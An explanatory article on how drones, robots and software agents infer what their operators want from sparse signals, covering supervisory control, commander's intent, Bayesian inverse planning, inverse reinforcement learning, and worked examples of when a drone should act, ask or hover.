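# How autonomous systems infer what their operators want from few signals

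## What operator intent is and why a machine has to infer it

Intent inference means working out what a person wants from the little they have said or done. The system that does this may be a robot, a group of drones or a software agent. Its operator is the person it acts for, who may also direct or correct it. Operators rarely spell out everything they want, because they lack the time and often can't know in advance what the machine will run into. The machine therefore has to infer the rest, and it can do so incorrectly.

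Someone surveying a flooded levee with a drone may also have to answer a radio and monitor road closures on her own. If she steers the drone turn by turn, the survey stalls whenever she looks away, her corrections arrive late, and she misses a crack that passes under the camera during a radio call. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) measured a similar effect in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*. Their 24 pilots flew one or two simulated drones to a series of target points while watching the ground for unexpected targets and the aircraft for faults. The pilots did worse at all three tasks with two drones than with one, and automating the flight path recovered some of the loss.

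A simple formula expresses the limit. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can handle:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If a drone can fly alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can handle five such drones, a fan-out of five. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that this leaves out the time a vehicle in trouble spends waiting, which may happen because the operator is busy with another vehicle or hasn't noticed the trouble yet. They added waiting time to IT, so a two-minute wait reduces the fan-out from five to three.

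In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of four armed drones, including wait times lowered the estimated operator capacity by up to 67%, mostly because of problems the operator hadn't noticed. Even when the drones ran themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. These are upper bounds, and Cummings and Mitchell don't propose using them to staff a control room. A machine that infers intent well could raise capacity, since it can go longer unattended and needs fewer words when it does need attention. A machine that infers badly creates another problem for the operator to notice, which adds to the main cause of lost capacity.

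In supervisory control, an operator directs a machine without steering it. The operator sets goals, watches and occasionally intervenes, while the machine senses, compares what it senses with the goal, and corrects itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined this arrangement for semiautonomous underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. On the levee, the operator draws a box on a map and presses start. This saves her a great deal of steering, but the machine now has to make the decisions she would have made with the stick, such as how low to fly or whether to circle back to a dark patch.

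Research on plan recognition, in which a program works out someone's plan from observed actions, dates from the 1970s. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, describes how engineers in the 1980s began building "associates" that matched a pilot's inputs against a graph of goals and plans, and later built versions for helicopters, command posts and cyber defense. Statistical methods for learning goals came next, followed by language-model agents, which take a typed request and carry out many steps on their own.

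### Four layers of intent

Intent is what the operator wants achieved and the limits on how it may be done, whether or not she has stated them. Holder (2017), in *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, uses a looser working definition that covers what the human wants the robot to do and, in some circumstances, the robot's ability to infer the purpose behind it. This definition combines intent with the ability to infer it, and the two are better kept separate.

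Intent also has layers. The first is the next action the operator wants, such as a descent toward the dark patch. The second is her goal, a picture of the whole levee by dusk. The third is the constraints on how to reach it, such as keeping away from the houses and saving enough battery to get home. The last is her priorities, which determine whether, if the light fails early, she would rather have the full length in poor detail or sharp images of the worst stretch. She may never have considered this, because priorities tend to become clear only when two things a person wants conflict.

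Most systems estimate the more visible part of intent, which is what the person is doing or aiming at. Of the 21 entries in Schneider's literature survey, 13 estimate only this. His own proposal, Operationalized Intent, covers how the operator wants the work done, and it has two parts.

The first part of operator intent is a ranked list of quality goals, such as fuel efficiency or image detail, whose order changes during the mission. A quality goal must be one the machine can trade away when another matters more. "Operate safely" does not qualify because nobody would accept trading it away. The second part is a list of execution constraints, each marked normal, enforced (currently limiting the machine) or overridden. The overridden status is necessary because, for example, an aircraft could never land if its minimum safe altitude could not be overridden.

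The same surveillance order can produce quite different flights. An operator facing an enemy that can detect the aircraft may want it to fly fast, keep its distance and capture enough detail in a single pass. Against a weaker enemy, she may prefer to fly slowly, save fuel and watch for longer. Schneider tested whether software could estimate how operators rank such priorities from a simulated drone mission and reports that its accuracy was "heuristically acceptable", which is encouraging but a modest standard.

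Researchers label the layers of intent differently. In *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) describe a search-and-rescue platform on which intent ranges from the mission frame down to steering. They classify accelerating and braking as "how" and trade-offs as "what", whereas Schneider classifies trade-offs as "how". Comparing claims about intent inference therefore requires checking which layer each system infers.

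Holder's framework sorts the problem differently, by how much a robot has to supply for itself. It has seven types.

| Type | Example | What the robot must work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | "Go to Waypoint 1 and watch" | The exact path |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Which car, and behind from whose viewpoint |
| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | Who could see it, and from where |
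| 4. Determine tasking | Search these buildings for threats | What counts as a threat, and how sure to be before moving on |
| 5. Adaptation | Break off scouting to help a casualty | That the situation has changed, and what now comes first |
| 6. Several humans | Two soldiers make conflicting requests | Whose input counts, and whose prevails |
| 7. No consistent input | A mission-level role with a desired end state | Which tasks serve the end state, and at what risk |

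Holder argues that a real test of intent begins only at type 4, because in the lower types the robot still has explicit orders about what to do. This distinction helps in judging demonstrations. A robot that finds its own way behind the right car has solved a hard problem of language and vision, but it hasn't shown that it can depart from an order to serve the order's purpose. The framework is based on a literature review and conversations with practitioners, and Holder allows that a lower type may be harder than a higher one in a given application.

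### Commander's intent and mission command

Armies have long had this problem with people. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines commander's intent as a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that subordinates can act on without further orders when events depart from the plan. In mission command, the wider approach built on this idea, superiors state the result they want and why, and leave the method to the subordinates at the scene.

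When the enemy does something unexpected, a road turns out to be impassable, or a unit uses up its supplies, no one at headquarters can keep up with the decisions that follow. Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, thought the advantage of constant personal intervention was "largely illusory", because the commander takes over other people's work and adds to his own until he can't do it. He was describing the fan-out problem more than a century before there was a formula for it.

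The doctrine also covers when to depart from orders. Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation. If there is time, they report what has changed and recommend an action. If they can't reach the commander, or the opportunity is about to pass, they act within the commander's intent. The US Army calls this disciplined initiative. The intent is both a goal and a limit on what subordinates may do. The limit matters for machines because an action may serve the operator's goal without having the operator's permission.

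Grant's orders to Sherman in April 1864 are a good example of the practice. Grant told him to break up Johnston's army and push as far as he could into the enemy's interior, left the method to him, and asked to see his plan. Sherman sent the plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else, which he had inferred from Grant's aim. His reply let Grant check that inference before any troops marched.

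Even trained officers often misread a commander's intent. Holder recounts a field experiment in which Shattuck had battalion commanders write orders, gave their company commanders news that upset the plan, and asked the battalion commanders to judge the responses. Only 17 of 32 responses matched the intent, and six of those matched poorly, so only about a third were good matches. How long a pair had worked together made no significant difference, and some pairs disagreed about what a word like "delay" meant. The sample is small and the battalion commanders scored responses to their own orders, but these officers shared a doctrine and a language, which gave them more to draw on than a machine has.

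A study by Winner and colleagues, described in Holder's review, suggests a partial remedy. Intent statements that listed priorities, such as how much risk or cost to accept, produced better shared understanding and better adaptation than statements that named preferred courses of action. This fits Schneider's emphasis on ranked quality goals, though the finding comes from people reading orders.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for extending mission command to robots because they think the more common ideal of "meaningful human control" assumes unintelligent machines and micromanagement. Their argument is conceptual, and they rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. The definition of commander's intent also varies by country. The Australian doctrine they use includes the method, whereas the American version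 includes only the purpose and end state.

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent into machine action. DIU (2026) asked for systems that accept voice, text and touch, and plain language about "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which nearly match the layers above. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), the aim is to let any service member give such orders, instead of requiring a specially trained pilot for each drone. The prize is evidence of demand for this software, but not of whether it will work.

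### Signals, and why they are sparse

Chris Miller, whose argument Schneider discusses, thinks that automated guessing at unspoken intent is too prone to error. He would rather have operators state their intent by calling "plays", prearranged routines with names, as in team sports. Schneider replies that a play called at a high level still leaves open how to run it in the situation at hand. He concludes that the operator should state what to do and the machine should infer how. That seems sensible for a trained crew on a familiar mission. It helps less when no routines have been arranged in advance, as when someone types a one-off request to a software agent.

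A signal is anything the operator does, says or leaves undone that carries evidence of intent. Each kind leaves something out:

- A spoken order usually names a goal and skips most of its limits.
- A joystick nudge gives an exact direction and no reason.
- A correction shows that the last action was wrong, but not whether the machine misread the goal or broke a constraint.
- Gaze can settle which parked car the operator means, though people also look at things that merely distract them.
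- A choice between two routes ranks those two routes and no others.
- Silence may be approval, or the operator may be busy, or the radio may be dead.
- A written prompt can carry more than any of these, but its author leaves out whatever seems too obvious to write.

In an example from Maben and colleagues, an operator driving a ground robot toward a survivor encounters debris and pulls back on the joystick. She might be giving up, trying to get a better look, or looking for another route. Only her later actions narrow down the reason. She studies the debris on camera, judges it dangerous, and steers around it, preferring stability to speed. Software that had to help when she pulled back would have had only that one movement from which to infer her intent.

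Signals are sparse when they are too few or too coarse to determine the operator's intent without assumptions. Nine quality goals, for example, can be ranked in 362,880 orders. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so it takes at least 19 answers to guarantee finding the right order. No one flying a drone over a flood will answer that many questions, so the machine has to start with some idea of which orders are likely.

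Most of the research handles this with probabilities. It represents what the operator wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. For the levee survey, the rule might give a point for every meter photographed and subtract fifty for flying over a house. The relative sizes of the numbers reflect her priorities. The machine isn't given the true rule, so it assigns a probability to each of several candidates. These probabilities are called the prior before a signal and the posterior after it.

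Suppose the drone's software starts with a 70% probability that the operator wants full coverage and a 30% probability that she wants close inspection of damage. She then nudges the drone down toward a dark patch. Suppose also that an operator who wants coverage would do this 10% of the time, and one who wants inspection 60% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for coverage and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for inspection. The posterior probability of inspection is therefore 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%, up from 30% before the nudge. This result depends on the assumed 10% and 60%, and if she was in fact dodging a power line, the software now assigns a higher probability to the wrong goal. Maben and colleagues plan to add this kind of updating to their platform.

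Time pressure, hostile conditions and incomplete information make intent harder to infer. Under time pressure, the operator gives fewer and rougher signals, and the machine may have to act before the next one arrives. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people's performance fell markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In hostile conditions, an adversary can block signals, for instance by jamming a drone's radio link, or forge them, so an instruction may not have come from the operator. The operator and the machine may also each lack information that the other has. For example, a drone may have no access to a radio call that changed its operator's mind, and the operator may be unable to see a power line that the drone's camera has just picked up.

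## Theory: working back from a few actions to a goal

The posterior in the levee example depended on assumed probabilities of the downward nudge under each of the two goals. Inverse planning calculates such probabilities instead of assuming them. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would reach it. Inverse planning does this for every goal the operator might have, then compares the goals by how likely her actual behavior would be under each.

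*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people understand one another by working back from actions to goals. Its opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. The mathematics represents each explanation separately, and software that leaves one out has to account for the behavior using the others.

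### One nudge and three goals

The software starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each. For every goal it works out how good each available action would be. Baker and colleagues used mazes in which each step cost one point (a diagonal step cost √2, about 1.4), so a good move was one that left a short route to the goal. The software then turns these values into probabilities with the noisy-choice formula:

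P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The left side is the probability that an operator with that goal takes that action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the software computes the exponential for every available action, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the modeled operator chooses the better action. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always chooses the best action.

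Suppose a drone is hovering over a flooded town and its operator may want to send it to any of three places. North is a stretch of levee to the drone's left, Bridge is to its right, and South is straight behind it. Past flights suggest prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order. The operator nudges the stick to the right.

If she wants Bridge, a move right brings the drone one step closer and a move left takes it one step further away, so right is worth two points more than left. The difference is −2 for North and zero for South, because neither direction helps if she wants South. With only two actions, the probability of a nudge to the right is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)).

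| Goal | Prior | Value of right minus left | P(right) if β = 1 | Posterior if β = 1 | P(right) if β = 0.25 | Posterior if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.50 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Bridge | 0.30 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| South | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, as in the levee example. With β = 1, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.06 for North, 0.26 for Bridge and 0.10 for South, out of a total of 0.42, so one nudge has made Bridge the most likely goal.

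### Why the assumed noise matters as much as the signal

With β = 0.25, the same nudge to the right leaves North slightly ahead. Software that always heads for the most likely goal would therefore fly left at this setting and right at the higher one. Whether it should act on such odds or ask the operator first is a separate calculation. At the lower setting, the operator would have to nudge right four times in a row before Bridge passed the 62% it reached after one nudge at the higher setting.

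Raising β has a limited effect too. Even if the software assumed that the operator never made a mistake, one nudge could raise the probability of Bridge only to 75%, because someone going South might also nudge right half the time. β controls how much the software infers from a signal, up to a limit set by the layout of the goals.

Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the values, so a designer can't set it without also deciding what a point is worth. Designers usually estimate β from the operator's past behavior, which can mislead them when she is under time pressure. Someone who behaved like β = 1 in a quiet training session may well behave more like β = 0.25 with two radios going. Software that keeps the old setting will treat her mistakes as deliberate choices. If the designer chooses a low setting to be safe, the software will give too little weight to commands she meant.

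Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2024) prove in *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making* that if a person acts at random, the posterior never moves from the prior, however long the machine watches. They also simulated a person and a machine dividing five errands in a maze without talking. When the simulated person moved reliably, a machine that inferred the person's next errand did about as well as one that already knew it. When the person picked the best step only 40% of the time and otherwise moved at random, the inferring machine did only slightly better than one that ignored the person.

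Lin and colleagues' simulation used a different kind of noise from the formula above. Their simulated person takes the best action with some fixed probability and otherwise picks an action at random, so a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one. Under the noisy-choice formula, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. That is probably closer to how a careful pilot behaves when they can see what is at stake, but it is a worse description of someone whose thumb slips off the stick, since the chance of a slip doesn't depend on its consequences.

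### Goals that change

Baker and colleagues tested their account on sixteen people, who watched 99 short animations of "aliens", drawn as dots, moving through a maze with three marked goals, and rated which goal each alien was after. The participants' ratings correlated at 0.82 with a version of inverse planning in which the goal never changes, and at 0.97 with a version in which the alien may switch goals along the way.

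The fixed-goal version fitted best with β at 0.5, and the switching version with β at 2. The fixed-goal version can't represent a change of mind, so it can account for an alien turning around only as clumsy movement. Fitting it to those turns lowered β, which also weakens the evidence from every other move. A β estimated from real operators may contain the same error, since some of what looks like unreliable steering could be people changing their minds.

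It is less clear how much of this result is due to inverse planning. A crude rule that assumes the alien is heading wherever its latest move pointed correlated with people's ratings at 0.96. Inverse planning's advantage comes mostly from a few animations in which the latest move was ambiguous but the whole route was informative. In some of these, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, and people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B because an alien going to B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. Inverse planning captures this inference because it takes into account what the alien could have done instead, which the crude rule ignores.

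These results also measure agreement with human guesses about dots whose possible goals were shown on the screen. People can guess wrong, as the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment did about half the time.

To allow for a change of mind, the software moves a little probability from each goal to the others at every step, before it processes any new signal. Suppose the operator has a 0.05 chance per step of switching, split equally between the other two goals. After the nudge, Bridge stands at 0.62. One step later it keeps 95% of that and gains 2.5% of the 0.38 that the other goals hold, which comes to 0.60. If the operator then says and does nothing, and her silence carries no information, Bridge falls to about 0.39 after 20 steps, with South at 0.31 and North at 0.29, because the nudge is now too old to count for much.

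The probabilities drift toward one third each, even though the operator's habits favored North from the start, because the model assumes that the chance of a switch is split equally. If a switch instead meant drawing a new goal from the original priors, a long silence would bring North back to 0.5, and software that followed the most likely goal would eventually turn left. Two reasonable-looking versions of the model can therefore send the drone to different places during a radio blackout, when nobody can correct it.

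In *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021), Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues used the equal-split version for a simulated ground robot. In their two hardest scenarios, four experienced operators moved from one goal to another. The method's best guess was right 65–68% of the time, and 91–96% of the time when the operators could click on the goal they wanted.

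To explain the woman with the letter, the model needs one more extension, a subgoal on the way to the final goal. Baker and colleagues found that this version predicted people's judgments best when those people watched several routes that started in different places and all bent through the same spot. A single detour could be noise, but several detours through one point are hard to explain unless the point matters. A busy operator may supply only one route, which is too few to tell the difference.

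### From a list of goals to a learned reward function

A list of possible goals works for a drone with three places to go, but it works badly for an operator who cares about coverage, battery life and the people in the houses, and has never written down how much each one matters. Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the list with a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a machine to collect as much reward as possible under a given reward function, while the inverse method tries to infer the reward function from someone's behavior.

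In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behavior was optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it so. There are many, including one that gives zero reward for everything, since any behavior is optimal under it. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin, which linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find efficiently. This preference is sensible, but the observed behavior provides no evidence for it.

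*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents a method that accounts for people not always acting optimally. It gives each possible route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is the noisy-choice formula applied to whole routes. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes flown and houses overflown. Training adjusts the weights until the routes the model predicts have the same average features as the routes the person took. Many probability distributions would match those averages, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which assumes the least beyond them.

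Suppose the short way home passes over a house, a detour takes two minutes longer, and the operator has taken the detour on nine of ten flights. The natural logarithm of those nine-to-one odds is about 2.2, so the detour's reward is about 2.2 points higher than the short route's. The ten flights fit equally well with weights that subtract 1 point per minute and 4.2 points for flying over the house, or 0.1 points per minute and 2.4 points for the house.

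Watching the operator choose between a quick and a slow route over empty fields would settle how much she values saving a minute. But some ambiguity remains however many flights are observed, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains.

Ten flights is more than most operators will provide before they expect help. The practical solution is to learn the reward function from many people beforehand, then use the operator's few signals to infer the current goal. The companion paper *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The model could predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, or the destination of a partly driven route.

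The last of these is inverse planning again, with a better model of a sensible route. Unlike a record of past routes, a learned reward function also applies to streets or levees that nobody in the data has visited. The approach assumes that today's operator resembles the people in the data. A flood could easily make that assumption false, because an operator who normally avoids houses may now be looking for people on their roofs.

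### Corrections, comparisons and the off switch

Taxi drivers demonstrate the whole task, but the operator of an autonomous machine more often interrupts it, nudges it, picks between two options or hits the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these signals as a choice from a set of possible actions, which is usually not written down. To interpret a signal, the software needs a model of what else the person could have done. It also needs a way to translate each possible action into machine behavior, because a reward function can score a flight path but not a sentence or a button press. The noisy-choice formula then applies as before.

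| Signal | Menu | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path she picked |
| Demonstration | Every path she could have taken | The path she took |
| Correction | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switching off | Switch off, or leave it alone | Stopping here, as against carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any path that fits the words |
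| Praise or scolding | Good or bad | What the machine did, as against what she expected |

The signals an operator could have chosen often matter more than the literal meaning of the one she chose. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving. But an operator who wanted it to stay put could have just said that, so she probably wants it to go somewhere. Jeon and colleagues point out that linguists' standard model of this reasoning, in which listeners consider what a speaker could have said, is a special case of their formula.

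The operator can also choose to leave the machine alone, so her silence is evidence of what she wants. Suppose the drone is flying toward Bridge, and carrying on is worth two points more than stopping if she wants Bridge and two points less if she wants North. With β = 1, she would leave it alone 88% of the time if she wants Bridge and 12% of the time if she wants North. Each step of silence would then multiply the odds of Bridge over North by more than seven. The goal-switching example treated the same silence as uninformative, so the probability of Bridge decayed.

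Whether software should treat an operator's silence as approval depends on whether she was watching and could have stopped the drone. If an enemy is jamming the link, software that treats silence as approval will keep raising the probability that she approves, even while she is sending objections that can't get through.

Software can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, and each kind of signal can have its own β, since someone may be precise when comparing two flights on a screen and clumsy when pushing a robot arm. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations gave the most information when the software had little information about the goal, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The operator's choice of signal also gives information. An operator who switches a machine off when she could have corrected it probably thought that a correction wouldn't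 be enough.

All this depends on correctly identifying which actions the operator could choose from. If her controller can only raise or lower the drone, then pulling up at an obstacle may mean that she wanted to go around it and couldn't. Software that assumes she could steer in any direction would infer that she likes altitude. Jeon and colleagues warn that software with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Their paper mainly organizes earlier methods and adds a few small experiments. It explains how to interpret an operator who chooses in this way, but leaves open how closely real operators do.

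A system may also be able to infer an operator's preferences before it sees her act. In 2019, Shah and colleagues showed how to do this from the state in which people have left a place. In Jeon and colleagues' summary, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. People must have been walking around the carpet, so the robot should too. Robohub's *Learning Preferences by Looking at the World* explains that the inference depends on effort. A vase still standing in a busy room is evidence that people took care not to knock it over, but dust on the vase says little about their preferences because it settles without anyone's help.

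A single observation of a place can provide as much evidence as many signals, because the state of the place reflects many past choices. Suppose a carpet is untouched after people have crossed the room ten times. If they didn't care about the carpet and walked on it half the time, the chance of this is about one in a thousand. If they avoided it 95% of the time, the chance is 60%, so the untouched carpet favors the second explanation by about 600 to one. If nobody has crossed the room since the carpet was laid, its condition favors neither explanation. The method therefore needs an assumption about how long people have been acting on the place. It works poorly in a flooded town, because the water has rearranged much of what people left. The preferences it infers may also be those of the residents rather than the operator.

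### Operators who plan only a few steps ahead

The noisy-choice formula adds noise to each action, so it models an operator who knows the best plan but sometimes fails to follow it. Real people often make a bad plan and follow it faithfully.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modeled this second kind of mistake in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. In their model, a person puts a limited and somewhat random amount of effort into planning ahead, goes to a promising intermediate point, and then plans again. The software keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As new moves arrive, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the moves, and drops those that didn't. It can bring back a discarded goal if later moves make it plausible. Because the modeled person plans only a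 little at a time, the software doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

One puzzle is a maze with three colored gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. A player picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on a door that lies on the way to the blue one. This is a mistake, because the player needed to collect two more keys first and now can't reach the blue gem.

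Methods that assume every goal is achievable have no good way to interpret the player's opening that door, since the blue gem is out of reach. Yet the mistake is strong evidence that the player wanted the blue gem, because opening the door looks like a good idea only to someone who wants it and hasn't thought far enough ahead. Similarly, when a drone operator flies into a dead end, the machine can infer a good deal about where she was trying to go, at the point when help would be most useful.

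The source of an operator's errors also affects how evidence adds up. In the three-goal example with β = 1, an operator who wants North has a 12% chance of nudging right. If each nudge is a separate piece of evidence, five such nudges in a row have a probability of about one in 40,000, so the software would nearly rule out North. But if she has misread the map, one mistake accounts for all five nudges, and North remains quite possible. The earlier sum, in which four weak nudges outweighed one strong one, also treated each nudge as separate evidence.

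Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with a standard one that assumes random noise in the player's actions. Across ten recorded paths, six of them inefficient or failed, their method's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the standard method. In one path, the player turned back for a second key, and the standard method kept favoring the wrong gem because it treats backtracking as fairly normal random noise.

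Accuracy was more mixed. With three quarters of a path visible, the planning method picked the right gem 74% of the time. In a simulated computer break-in with 20 possible aims, it was right 87% of the time. The standard method did no better than chance on either puzzle, because both were too large for it to solve with the computation allowed. A version of the standard method that received the full recording in advance was right 80% of the time on the gem puzzle and 100% on the break-in. In a small taxi puzzle, the standard method was more accurate than the planning method.

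Most of the test paths came from simulated players that planned exactly as the software assumed. When simulated players gave up searching sooner than the software expected, its accuracy in the gem maze fell from 73% to 53%. Paths from human volunteers are a more relevant test. On those, the software was right 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in a word-building puzzle, which is encouraging, though there were only five volunteers.

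The software took under a second per step in the gem maze. In the break-in puzzle, it took over six minutes to start and then almost seven seconds per step, which is too slow for most aircraft.

### Language models as a source of goals and priors

Designers have usually written the candidate goals by hand, which is why the puzzles have three gems or 20 kinds of attack. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name the short list as a main limitation of their work, since people can pursue an unlimited range of goals. A goal that isn't on the list has a prior probability of zero, which stays zero no matter what evidence it is multiplied by. The operator could fly straight at a stranded family for ten minutes, and the software would still divide all the probability among North, Bridge and South.

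Given the day's orders, the map labels and a transcript of the radio traffic, a language model can now draft the list of possible goals, including ones no designer anticipated, and attach a rough probability to each. An inverse planner can then score the operator's actions against these goals as usual. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews machines that share control with patients and describes language models as the next frontier there. It also notes that probabilistic inference of intent depends heavily on the accuracy of its models and priors. That dependence remains when a language model supplies the priors.

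Suppose the operator typed "see if trucks can still get across" before takeoff, and a language model turned this into priors of 0.8 for Bridge and 0.1 each for North and South. One nudge to the right now puts Bridge at 85% even with β = 0.25, up from 39% with the old priors, which would have needed many nudges to reach 85%.

But suppose she has since heard on the radio that the north levee is failing, and she nudges left. With β = 0.25, it takes five left nudges for North to overtake Bridge. With a confident prior, the system needs fewer signals if the prior is right, but more if it is wrong or out of date. The goal-switching model helps here because it gradually weakens the old prior.

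The language model's probabilities also need checking, because a figure of 0.8 is useful only if goals rated at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The software also becomes too confident if it counts the same signal twice. This happens when the transcript that the language model reads already mentions the nudge and the planner then updates on the nudge again.

Many software agents built on language models skip the explicit calculation. They infer what the user wants while deciding what to do next, with no list of goals and no β that anyone can inspect or adjust. They may still infer intent well, but a designer has to test this on requests whose intended meaning is known.

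## Theory: when to act, ask or wait

After one nudge to the right, the software in the three-goal example estimated a 62% chance that the operator wanted the drone at Bridge. The drone could then fly there, ask her where she wants it, or hover until she gives another signal. The best choice depends on both that probability and how bad a wrong flight, an interruption or a delay would be for her.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed choosing whether to act, ask or wait by comparing the expected value of each. Mixed-initiative software sometimes acts unprompted and sometimes leaves the work to its user. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft's Outlook email program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one,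 or did nothing.

### What a question is worth

Suppose that flying to the right place is worth 10 points to the drone's operator, flying to the wrong place costs her 20, hovering is worth zero, and a question costs 2 points of her attention. Before rounding, the probability of Bridge is about 0.623, so flying there has an expected value of

0.623 × 10 − 0.377 × 20 = −1.3

If the drone asks, the operator names the place and the drone flies there, for a score of 10 − 2 = 8 points. Acting has a higher expected score than asking only if the probability p of Bridge satisfies 10p − 20(1 − p) > 8, which means p must be above 0.93. With β = 1, the operator would have to nudge right four times in a row to raise p that high.

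Other costs give other answers:

| Situation | Fly to Bridge | Ask | Hover | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake costs 20, question costs 2 | −1.3 | 8 | 0 | Ask |
| Mistake costs 20, question costs 12 | −1.3 | −2 | 0 | Hover |
| Mistake costs 5, question costs 2 | 4.3 | 8 | 0 | Ask |
| Mistake costs 5, question costs 12 | 4.3 | −2 | 0 | Fly |
| Mistake costs 20, question costs 12, hovering costs 5 | −1.3 | −2 | −5 | Fly |

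The drone shouldn't act just because its operator is too busy for questions. In the second row, acting on the guess would still do more harm than good on average, so the drone should hover. It should act on a 62% guess only if mistakes would also do little harm, or if delay would do a lot, as when the levee is about to give way. Time pressure tends to make questions more disruptive and delay more harmful, so it can favor either waiting or acting. Horvitz noticed similar opposing effects. Unwanted help does more harm when a user is deep in another task, which raises the probability LookOut needs before it acts, while a missed chance to help does more harm when she is rushed, which lowers that probability.

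Asking is also less sensitive to β. With β = 0.25, the software's best guess was North at 40%, and flying there would be worth about −8. Asking is still worth 8, because the operator's answer replaces the estimate, but only if she always answers correctly. If she names the wrong place 10% of the time, asking is worth 5, and if she does so more than about 27% of the time, hovering is better. An enemy who can forge her answers could easily push the error rate above 27%.

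LookOut asked a narrower question, only whether the user wanted one particular service. A drone could similarly ask "Shall I fly to Bridge?" and stay put if the answer is no. If the penalty is 20 for a mistake and 2 for a question, there are two thresholds for the probability that the operator wants the drone to fly to Bridge. Below 0.2, the drone should do nothing, because asking would usually interrupt the operator for no gain. Between 0.2 and 0.9 it should ask, and above 0.9 it should fly.

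Choosing the numbers is harder than the arithmetic. LookOut came with default values, and users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. Someone in the middle of a flood won't do that, so a designer has to guess in advance how bad each outcome would be for her.

Software can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. This follows one of Horvitz's twelve principles, which is to do less but do it correctly. Another is to pay attention to timing. Users spent more time on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with them. If a user ignored a question, LookOut eventually withdrew it, but left it up longer when it calculated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

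### Planning while the goal is uncertain

The table compares single decisions, but a drone makes many in a row. It could hover for one more nudge and then ask, or fly halfway and ask from there. The standard model for such sequences is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The software keeps probabilities for whatever it can't observe, here the operator's goal, and plans for how its own actions and her future signals will change them. It can therefore calculate what information is worth, so a good plan may include a question. Planning this way takes a lot of computation. With five possible actions and four possible signals at each step, ten steps give about ten trillion sequences.

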